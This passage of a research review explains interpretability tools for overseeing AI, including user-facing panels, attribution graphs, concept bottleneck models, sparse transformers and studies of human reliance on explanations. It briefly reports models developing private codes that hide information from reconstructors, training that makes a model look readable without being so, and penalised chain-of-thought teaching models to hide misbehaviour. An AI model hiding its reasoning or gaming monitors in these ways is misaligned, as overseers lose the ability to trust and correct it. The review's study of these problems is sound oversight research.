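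Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their details for advertising. Six said the display could be uncomfortable at times, particularly when it was wrong. One said a poor person might dislike having to correct the panel by marking herself as poor. Over all turns of the conversation, the readings were 58.6% accurate for women and 70.4% accurate for men.

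This accuracy figure comes from comparing the panel with what people said about themselves, so it doesn't measure whether the panel accurately showed the model's internal state. One man's panel showed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The panel was apparently showing an error the model had made about him, which explained the bad advice, and an overseer would want to see such errors.

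Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel described them correctly. That is a poor guide to whether the chatbot's advice deserves trust, since a chatbot can identify a user's age correctly and still recommend a dangerous exercise plan. The study measured people's attitudes and the accuracy of the readings, but not whether anyone made better decisions with the panel.

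### Pages for individual features

A panel shows a few properties that its designers chose in advance. To investigate an unfamiliar feature, an auditor can use a feature page, such as those on the public website Neuronpedia. The page typically shows passages that strongly activate the feature, with the relevant words highlighted, and the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The auditor has to work out what the examples have in common.

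The excerpts can leave out the text that caused a neuron to respond. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the responses of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B back to earlier words in the text. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's response only in the first three layers. In later layers, an auditor who reads a few words around the highlighted one may miss what the neuron was responding to.

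### How is an attribution graph built?

A feature page describes a feature's behaviour across many texts, but an auditor often needs to know what it did in one case. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one particular output and how they affected one another. Researchers often illustrate the method with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model completes with "Austin". They build the graph roughly as follows:

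1. Choose the units. Many graphs use features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP's computation with a small number of active features. Arora and colleagues use the MLP's own neurons.
2. Run the prompt and hold some parts of the computation fixed, such as where attention looks. This produces a simplified copy of the model in which influences are easier to trace.
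3. Estimate how much each feature contributed to the scores of the most likely next tokens: contribution = activation × gradient of the output score.
4. Estimate the influence of features on one another in a similar way, and draw these as arrows.
5. Prune the graph by removing features with small contributions.

Suppose Ana's agent gives the word "approve" a score of 10. The feature "familiar supplier" has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.8, so it contributes 2.4. The feature "changed bank details" has an activation of 4 but a gradient of −0.005, so it contributes −0.02. Arora and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5% of the output score, which is 0.05 here, so the graph keeps "familiar supplier" and drops "changed bank details". Pruning, like ranking features by their effect, can hide a warning that the agent represented but ignored.

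The threshold also determines how many features there are to read. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) kept the most influential features until they accounted for a chosen share of the total influence. A threshold of 0.4 left 40 to 80 features per graph, while 0.7 left about 585.

### Merging features into groups

Many features in a graph do nearly the same thing. The Dallas graph may contain a set of features that respond to Texas, and a reader needs to know only that the model represented Texas. Researchers therefore merge such features into groups, called supernodes, and name each one. They have mostly done this by hand, reading each feature's page, which can take one to two hours per graph. Three projects from 2026 automate the work.

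In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test each feature on four or five new prompts that resemble the original. In the Dallas prompt, one feature responded most strongly to the word "is", which could mean that it detects that word. In the new prompts, it responded to "is", "the" and "as", but only just before the word "capital". The program therefore named it "Say (capital)", meaning that it prepares the model to write "capital". The program assigns features to groups by fixed rules, so a researcher can see why it chose each group and correct the choice.

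Arora and colleagues' program, ADAG, groups features that respond to the same input words and have similar effects on the output. A language model then describes each group. A researcher still chooses the number of groups.

Patel and colleagues' method is simpler. One language model describes every feature, then sorts the descriptions into groups and tidies the result. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

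Each team compared its program with human annotators, but on different tests:

| Test | Human | Automatic | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo: changing the model's answer to "Austin" by altering groups | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| Arora and colleagues: predicting which input words matter to a group (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.77 | – |
| Arora and colleagues: predicting a group's effect on the output (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.81 | – |
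| Patel and colleagues: picking the feature that belongs to a group, out of ten | 66.6% | 80.8% | 22.1% |
| Patel and colleagues: picking the five texts that activate a group, out of ten | 81.8% | 81.7% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups and descriptions did about as well as the human ones or better, but every comparison has a weakness. Birardi and Paulo had only one human-annotated graph, for Dallas. For the other 49 states, both versions of the test used groups made by the program. The human version also had nearly the same effect with much less for an auditor to read, since the annotator put only 21 features into five groups while the program put 458 into eight.

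Arora and colleagues compared one expert's descriptions with the best of 20 machine-written ones, which they chose using the same score they used for the comparison. Patel and colleagues used a language model in place of the reader in their tests. None of the five tests measures whether a program groups the same features together as a person would.

Patel and colleagues made graphs for 100 questions similar to the Dallas one. In 97 of them, their program found a group for the unspoken intermediate step, such as Texas. Strengthening these groups raised the probability of the right answer, and suppressing them lowered it. For arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about how the model calculates.

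Automation also lets auditors search for graphs worth reading. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, examined ten by hand, and judged two of the ten interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". The graph contained several groups related to rivers, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This kind of search can save auditors a lot of reading, but they will see only the graphs that the rating model scores highly.

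### Do written explanations help?

A grouped graph is still a technical diagram. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that adds written explanations for non-specialists. ELIA shows a heatmap of influential input words, a map that compares the user's prompt with familiar tasks, and an attribution graph. A model that can read images receives each picture with a summary of the data and describes it in plain language.

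ELIA also splits its explanations into claims and checks them against the data. For the graphs, 297 of 308 claims passed. But the model that writes the explanations also judges their more abstract claims. It approved a statement that the early layers "lay the groundwork" by recognising key terms and basic syntax, partly because early layers are generally thought to handle syntax. Such a statement could be approved for almost any graph. The check can't detect errors in the graph itself.

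Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The researchers took this small gap as a sign that the written explanations had made up for a lack of experience. But no group saw the same pages without the explanations, so the study doesn't show that they helped. The questions may simply have been easy, and participants often relied on the person running the session for context.

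### Letting people test an attribution

Readers of a graph or a ranked list have to take its claims about causes on trust unless they can change something and see what happens. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine learning researchers and engineers a tool for doing this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The tool listed SAE features in order of their contribution to CLIP's answer. Each feature had a slider that set *m* to a value between −1 and 1:

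new activation = old activation × (1 + *m*)

At −1, the slider switched the feature off, and at 1, it doubled the feature's activation.

The participants investigated two faults in CLIP: it misclassified a picture because of words written over it, and it assigned women to lower-status jobs than men. For each fault, they first saw only the list of contributions, then received the sliders. One participant weakened features related to text and strengthened those related to bananas, which lowered the probability of the wrong answer, "zebra", from 72% to 11% and raised that of "banana" to 80%.

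All eight participants corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Before they had the sliders, two participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. After using the sliders, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. That is a better reason, but participants always used the sliders second, so practice may explain part of the shift.

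Correcting an answer is also easier than explaining it. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the responsible feature. Strengthening "banana" can correct the answer whatever caused the error, so it doesn't test a particular explanation as switching off the text features does. The tool also displayed the correct label for each image, which an overseer usually doesn't have. Both faults were visible in the images, and Labarta and colleagues caution that the success rate may not hold for subtler ones.

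In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) argues that people understand a system by manipulating it rather than by receiving explanations. Her proposed interface would let readers follow a token through the layers on a two-dimensional map and add notes, as readers once did in the margins of manuscripts. As of March 2026, she had an early prototype for GPT-2 and planned to test it in workshops. Compressing each activation's 768 numbers into two coordinates discards most of the detail, so a shift on the map might not reflect any important change in the model.

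### Linking readings to purposes

Control room designers have long faced a similar problem. An operator in a power station may have hundreds of accurate readings and still not know whether the plant is safe. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed, addresses this by showing how low-level readings relate to the purposes they serve. Designers first describe the system at several levels, usually five. The table applies the idea to a milk pasteurisation plant and, as an invented example, to Ana's agent.

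| Level | Milk plant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Produce safe milk | Pay genuine invoices to the right accounts |
| Constraints | Heat supplied must equal heat absorbed and lost | Account numbers must match the company's records |
| Functions | Heat the milk, then cool it | Compare the invoice with the records |
| Components | Heaters, pumps and valves | Groups of features, such as "mismatched details" |
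| Physical detail | One valve is half open | One activation scores 2.2 along a direction |

Operators move down the levels to find out how the system achieves something, and up to find out why a component matters. If Ana's screen showed that an account number broke a company rule, she could act on that without more detail. An auditor could continue down to the features and activations behind the warning.

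Obolonkova (2025), in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, applied this approach to a language model that predicts people's occupations from text. Her dashboard shows imbalances in the data and in the model's results across occupations. A separate view explains individual predictions using SHAP values, which estimate how much each input word contributed. The design therefore links predictions to fairness, but does not link activations to their functions.

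That link is much harder to make for a neural network than for a milk plant. Engineers know what each valve does because they put it there for a reason, and they can use the laws of physics to tell when two readings can't both be right. Nobody assigned roles to a model's features. A line from "mismatched details" up to "compare the invoice with the records" represents a hypothesis, and if it is drawn like a pipe in a plant diagram, an overseer may mistake it for an established fact.

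### What should go on the screen?

The studies support starting with a small overview. ELIA's main graph overwhelmed participants, but they praised a view that let them explore one part of the network at a time. TalkTuner shows only the most likely value for each attribute until the user opens a menu. A designer can't choose the overview's contents by contribution scores alone, though, because that would leave out the changed bank details.

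Each item in the overview should link to the evidence behind it. In Labarta and colleagues' study, seven of the eight participants valued the example images that activated a feature, while four found the text descriptions confusing. These are opinions, but Arora and colleagues give an example of a misleading label. They studied a prompt that sometimes made Llama give dangerous advice about pills. Their program labelled one group of neurons "urgent medication reminders", but after examining the group, the researchers concluded that it seemed to control instruction-following in general. An auditor who saw only the label could have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

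Displays should also show how uncertain their readings are, and designers need to check those estimates under real conditions. TalkTuner's probes were right at least 94% of the time on machine-written conversations, but with real people the panel's accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. A confidence percentage learned from machine-written conversations could therefore be too high for real ones. A percentage is also easy to misread, because 90% might mean that the model is fairly sure of the user's age or that the probe is fairly sure what the model represents. TalkTuner's "unknown" label is clearer, and Ana could use a similar message when a tool has no reliable reading of an invoice.

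An auditor also needs a way to test whether the display is accurate. Arora and colleagues did this with the pill prompt, to which Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. When they switched off a group labelled "pills safety redirect", the figure rose to 88%, which supports the label. But the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%, so the change had disrupted other parts of the model's behaviour too. Of Labarta and colleagues' eight participants, three worried about such side effects and only one correctly understood what the slider did.

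Ana shouldn't have to adjust activations. She could have the agent process a copy of the invoice with the old account number restored. If its recommendation stayed the same, she would know that the new account number hadn't affected it, and she could call the supplier herself.

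## Can models be trained to have more legible internal states?

Probes, written explanations and dashboards translate the internal states of a finished model that wasn't trained to be readable. Developers can instead train a model to have more legible states. They can make it base its answers on named concepts, limit its connections, train it to keep chosen facts easy to read, or teach it to group things as people do. Only those who control a model's training can use these methods, which usually reduce accuracy or require more computing power or labelling work.

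### Answering only through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have chosen, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to hold one number per concept and training each number to match human labels.

Suppose Ana's company trained a fraud checker this way, with three concepts scored from 0 to 1. The checker holds a payment if its risk score exceeds 0.5:

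risk = 0.6 × changed bank details + 0.4 × new email address − 0.2 × familiar supplier

For one invoice, the checker predicts scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The risk is 0.06 + 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.22, so it approves the payment. Ana can see that the account number is new, so she changes the first score from 0.1 to 1. The risk rises to 0.76, and the checker holds the payment. Changing a probe's reading would not change the model's answer, because the model doesn't use the probe to reach it.

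Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and the other identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44. On the birds, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary one 17.5%. The bottleneck model also predicted concepts more accurately than probes trained on the ordinary network, getting 3% of bird attributes wrong instead of 9%.

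Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came automatically from the dataset's labels, so the experiment shows how much accurate corrections could help, but it didn't test whether radiologists would notice which concepts were wrong.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the two halves of the model. If the second half learned from the true concepts, it responded best to corrections but did slightly worse on X-rays without them. The researchers could also train both halves together to minimise

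loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

With a very small λ, training penalized the X-ray model only slightly for inaccurate concepts, and replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its answers slightly worse.

### When a concept score carries extra information

That failure is a sign of leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose the fraud checker gives "changed bank details" a score of 0.80 for an ordinary change of bank, and 0.95 when the signature also looks forged. Ana reads both as "the details have changed". But the second half of the model can learn that scores above 0.9 indicate a forged signature, even though forgery is not on the model's list of concepts. If Ana confirms an honest change by setting the score to 1, the model may treat the invoice as forged.

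Researchers describe this kind of leakage with the inequality

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also leak information about another concept.

Leakage doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared pairs of models that predicted concepts and answers about equally well but leaked different amounts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes one way to detect leakage, which starts with the concepts least related to the answer. Two simple classifiers are trained to predict the answer, one from the model's predicted values for those concepts and one from their true values. If the first classifier does better, the predicted values contain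 information beyond the concepts themselves.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If "scales" is missing from its list, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it fills such gaps while the model still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training models to answer accurately when all their concepts have been corrected.

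Ana could then still correct the checker, but she could no longer work out from the three scores why it made a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This is only partly convincing, because a checker that used only the three concepts would miss more fraud, but its scores would account for every decision it made. Experts can probably list most of what matters in a knee X-ray, but it is hard to see how anyone could do the same for an agent that handles many kinds of work.

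### Removing most of a model's connections

Developers can also make a model simpler without choosing any concepts. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another. In an ordinary (dense) model, nearly all weights are non-zero, so each neuron is connected to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which most weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

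The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

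Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign that one list is nested inside another. Because the average falls as a list gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a simple list with one bracket in ten tokens. The full model did often make this mistake, and dense models of similar ability made it too.

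A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even in these small models, a researcher needed about a day to understand one circuit, and the team had chosen three circuits that looked simple. The 16-fold figure measures only the size of circuits and doesn't show how well people understood them.

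Sparse models may still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's "quotation mark type" from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. They call this result preliminary and suggest training such a paired model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, which would avoid the need to explain everything a large model does.

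### Training a model to keep chosen facts readable

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, proposes a cheaper change called decodability supervision. Ordinary natural language autoencoders (NLAs) leave the target model unchanged. Dingeto's method, RECAP, instead trains the target model to store chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. During training, small predictors read the model's activations at one layer and try to recover those facts:

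loss = next-token error + w × predictors' error

The number w determines how much the second goal matters. For Ana's agent, one such fact might be whether the account number matches the company's records. The correct answers come from outside the model, so developers need a way to establish them.

Dingeto first tested the idea on short texts generated from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. With ordinary target models, the NLA developed a private code in all five standard training runs. It used false words that its own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes in their NLAs and found little sign of them. With RECAP-trained target models, the codes disappeared, and new NLAs described the chosen facts correctly almost every time.

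The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared recently. Because the model might have adapted to the original predictors, Dingeto tested it with newly trained probes. These ranked a passage with a word above one without it 97–99% of the time, compared with 77–80% for a model without RECAP. The model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 1%, within the margin of error. With 512 words it fell by 13–18%, although those runs also used a larger w.

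An NLA trained on the new model still conveyed only part of this information. 44% of the words it reported as being in the text were actually there, compared with 6% for an NLA trained on the ordinary model. When probes were used to check the NLA's claims, they ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaced true words in an explanation with false ones, choosing replacements that hardly affected the reconstruction score. The probes still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while probes for the ordinary model did no better than chance.

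These probes can check only facts that developers chose in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. If the developers of Ana's agent already had a reliable probe for mismatched account numbers, they could show her its reading directly, and she would hardly need the NLA's sentence. Developers also have to keep using the predictors in any further training, because the facts became harder to read within a few hundred steps of training without them. Most of the evidence comes from single runs, and Dingeto has not tested the method on a large model.

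### Grouping things as people do

A model's concepts may be hard to name because it groups things differently from people. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to change how image models group things. In one model, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits, because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

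The researchers started with a test in which people look at three images and choose the odd one out. A model can take the same test by comparing its activations for the three images and choosing the one outside the most similar pair. Human answers are expensive to collect, so the researchers first adjusted a "teacher" model to imitate an existing set of them. The teacher then judged a much larger collection of images, and the researchers trained other models to reproduce its similarity judgments.

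On comparisons between broad categories, the original models chose the same image as most people 36–57% of the time. The retrained models did so 66–69% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another (62%). Retraining also moved lizards closer to other animals in the models' internal representations. The models' uncertainty became more like people's, in that they were less certain about the comparisons that took people longer.

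This change generally improved performance. When the models had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. The main added work was collecting human judgments and retraining the models.

Google DeepMind (2025) described the work as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems", but the results don't show that the retrained models are easier to understand. The people in these tests compared images. They weren't asked to predict what a model would do or explain why it had made a mistake. A model trained to group things as people do might also lose useful concepts that people lack. If developers trained Ana's agent to group invoices exactly as clerks do, it might stop detecting a warning sign that no clerk had noticed.

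### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Developers can adjust how interpretable some systems must be. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors of AI-written text. They had a language model label sparse autoencoder features and score the labels, discarded every feature whose label scored below a chosen threshold, and trained a simple classifier on the rest. A higher threshold leaves fewer features but more accurate labels.

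The table shows the detectors' accuracy as F1 scores out of 100. "Familiar" texts resemble the training data, and "unfamiliar" texts come from a separate test set that differs from the training data.

| Source of the features | Familiar, all features | Familiar, threshold 0.7 | Unfamiliar, all features | Unfamiliar, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model, standard SAE | 91.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
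| General language model, SAE adapted to these texts | 92.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Model trained to detect AI text, SAE adapted to it | 97.5 | 96.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |

The detection model without an SAE scored 98.0 on familiar texts and 75.2 on unfamiliar ones. The loss in accuracy from making the detector interpretable depended on the features. Removing poorly labelled features lowered the standard SAE's score on unfamiliar texts by eight points but did not lower the adapted SAE's. The detector with the adapted SAE was also far more accurate on those texts than the model without an SAE.

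The threshold also made the explanations somewhat more faithful. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled property at a time, then compared how much the detector's verdict changed with the importance it had assigned to the corresponding feature. The two matched more closely when the detector used only well-labelled features.

An auditor can use the labels to decide what should count as evidence. In a set of academic peer reviews, one feature responded to double colons after bold headings. It appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. The auditor might remove it, since a person could easily adopt the same formatting. But a high score doesn't guarantee a precise label. In an informal check, about half the labels the researchers examined were somewhat too broad. The checks relied on language models and other automated measures,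 so they don't show whether a teacher or editor would be better at judging the detector's verdicts.

### Could training only make a model look readable?

Training tends to improve whatever researchers measure, so rewarding small circuits or accurate reconstructions may produce a model that scores well without being any easier to understand correctly.

Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. The reconstructions then matched the activations more closely, but only because the activations had lost information that probes could previously read. The model still predicted text as well as before. An overseer who saw only the reconstruction score would have thought the explanations had improved.

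Leakage scores can mislead in the same way. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept-based model, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore did not explain its answers.

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program also raised this objection against sparse models, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The researcher repeated the main experiment and confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits also found one for a meaningless task, writing "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she".

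Some circuits for real tasks were also wrong. One model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences that mentioned two people. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed by using the wrong person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, many of the circuits failed almost completely, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Even a full understanding of one of these circuits would have given an overseer the wrong explanation of how the model chose pronouns.

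The researcher blames the search method, not sparse training. Freezing or switching off thousands of nodes at once can create a working circuit that the full model never uses. One commenter suggested switching off many different random or deliberately difficult combinations of nodes, since a faithful circuit should keep working in most cases. The replication also set unused nodes to zero, whereas the original set them to their average values. This change produced smaller circuits that may have been less faithful. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a stronger test by correctly predicting mistakes the full model made on new inputs.

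The same problem can affect tools that translate finished models, even if those models had no special training to make them legible. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a transcoder, the kind of tool behind many attribution graphs, on a small artificial model whose workings were known. The transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results.

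Dingeto responds by rewarding a model for storing facts that can be checked independently, not for matching its own explanation. New probes can then test whether the training worked. In one run, the original predictors had reduced their error by always predicting that a word was absent, and the new probes showed that the model had learned nothing useful. This approach differs from penalising a model whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour. Dingeto cites earlier research in which penalising a model when a monitor flagged its chain of thought taught the model to hide its misbehaviour.

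Even so, the model may not use a fact that a probe can read. The RECAP-trained model's behaviour barely changed when Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts. An overseer could read those facts correctly and still learn almost nothing about why the model acted as it did.

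## Do people judge a model better when they see its internal states explained?

To find out whether a tool would help Ana, researchers would have to compare clerks who see its explanations with clerks who see only the invoice and the agent's recommendation. Very few researchers have run this kind of experiment with readings of a model's internal states. The TalkTuner study recorded users' opinions of its panel but didn't measure whether the panel improved their decisions, and the experiment in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts had no control group.

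Researchers have run many more experiments with other kinds of explanation, such as a simple model's formula, highlighted parts of the input, or a model's own written reasons. These experiments show how people react to an explanation when the model is right and when it is wrong, but they can't show whether people are able to use readings of a model's internal states.

### Showing designers the traits of their chatbot

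In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any conversation. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a display of the chatbot's traits, predicted from its internal states. The other 38, the control group, saw only definitions of the traits.

The display covered eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. To find the direction for empathy, the researchers had a small Llama model answer 40 questions, sometimes with instructions to be compassionate and sometimes with instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. They then measured how far the activation at the last token of a participant's prompt lay along this direction:

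score = (activation · direction) / length of direction

Suppose the averages were (3, 1) for compassionate answers and (1, 1) for detached ones. The direction would be (2, 0), and a prompt with the activation (1.5, 4) would score 3 / 2 = 1.5. The program rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits. It drew each trait as a wedge on a ring, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

People who saw the display rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and trusted their chatbots more than the control group did (5.60 compared with 5.13). But both groups wrote a similar number of prompt versions (1.64 compared with 1.58), and their final chatbots had similar trait scores. People who saw the display were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

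Even the effect on trust is uncertain. The difference in trust was the only significant one among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers (p = 0.042). If the display had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The display group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the display, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The study could also have missed small benefits. With 80 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

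Before the display appeared, all participants guessed how strongly their prompt would produce each trait. Their guesses differed significantly from the internal readings for 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse, counting opposites such as "honest" and "sycophantic" separately. People expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the readings indicated. The researchers conclude that people need such tools. But nobody guessed again after seeing the display, so the study doesn't show that the display improves predictions.

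The researchers also compared the guesses with the readings rather than with the chatbots' behavior. They had validated the readings on machine-written prompts that called for a trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the readings for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination. So when a participant's guess about hallucination differed from the reading, the reading may have been wrong.

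This validation also shows only that the readings track what a prompt asks for, which the prompt's writer already knows. The display would be more useful if it showed when the chatbot was likely to depart from the prompt. One participant described such a case. She had asked for honesty, the display showed that honesty was not a priority, and the chatbot then gave her false information. A single report can't show how often this happens. Karny and colleagues suggest that designing a supportive chatbot may have been too easy a task for the display to make a difference.

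### Showing people a model's formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four apartment-price experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Seeing the weights of a simple formula could make people worse at noticing its large mistakes. This is the best evidence on how transparency affects decisions, but the experiments showed people a model's structure, not its internal states.

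In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group had no model. The other groups had a model with two or eight features and saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models made the same predictions, with one exception, so the groups differed mainly in how much of the model they could see.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

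The last apartment tested whether people would notice a large mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 higher than one of the same size with a single bathroom. Participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than those who didn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how close participants stayed to the prediction, so the effect may depend on how unusual the apartment is.

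Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who are busy with the weights may not look closely at the apartment. And people who can calculate the model's prediction have already written down a figure that is too high before they make their own estimate, which may pull that estimate upwards, an effect called anchoring.

Seeing a model's structure can still help people with a different task, finding where the model goes wrong. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, and the researchers noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where most did well, and the model had learned from their good outcomes. The apartment researchers similarly used the large weight their own formula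 gave to bathrooms to work out which apartments it would overprice.

So the same information can help an auditor look for a model's weaknesses in advance but distract an operator who has to judge one case. This may well be true of internal readings too, although nobody has tested it. The apartment formula was short, complete and correct, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces several paragraphs, many of them false, and would probably leave Ana even less attention for the invoice.

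### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. A good explanation should help them tell correct advice from wrong advice, but an explanation can also make all advice more convincing.

Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants either judged whether product reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance exam, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave written reasons for the exam answers. The advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

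Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose Ana's agent is right about 80 of 100 difficult invoices, and Ana can only accept or reverse each recommendation.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice reversed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |

Her accuracy is the same in both cases, but she lets through eight of the agent's mistakes without explanations and twelve with them. If those mistakes are fraudulent payments, the explanations have made her a worse overseer. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

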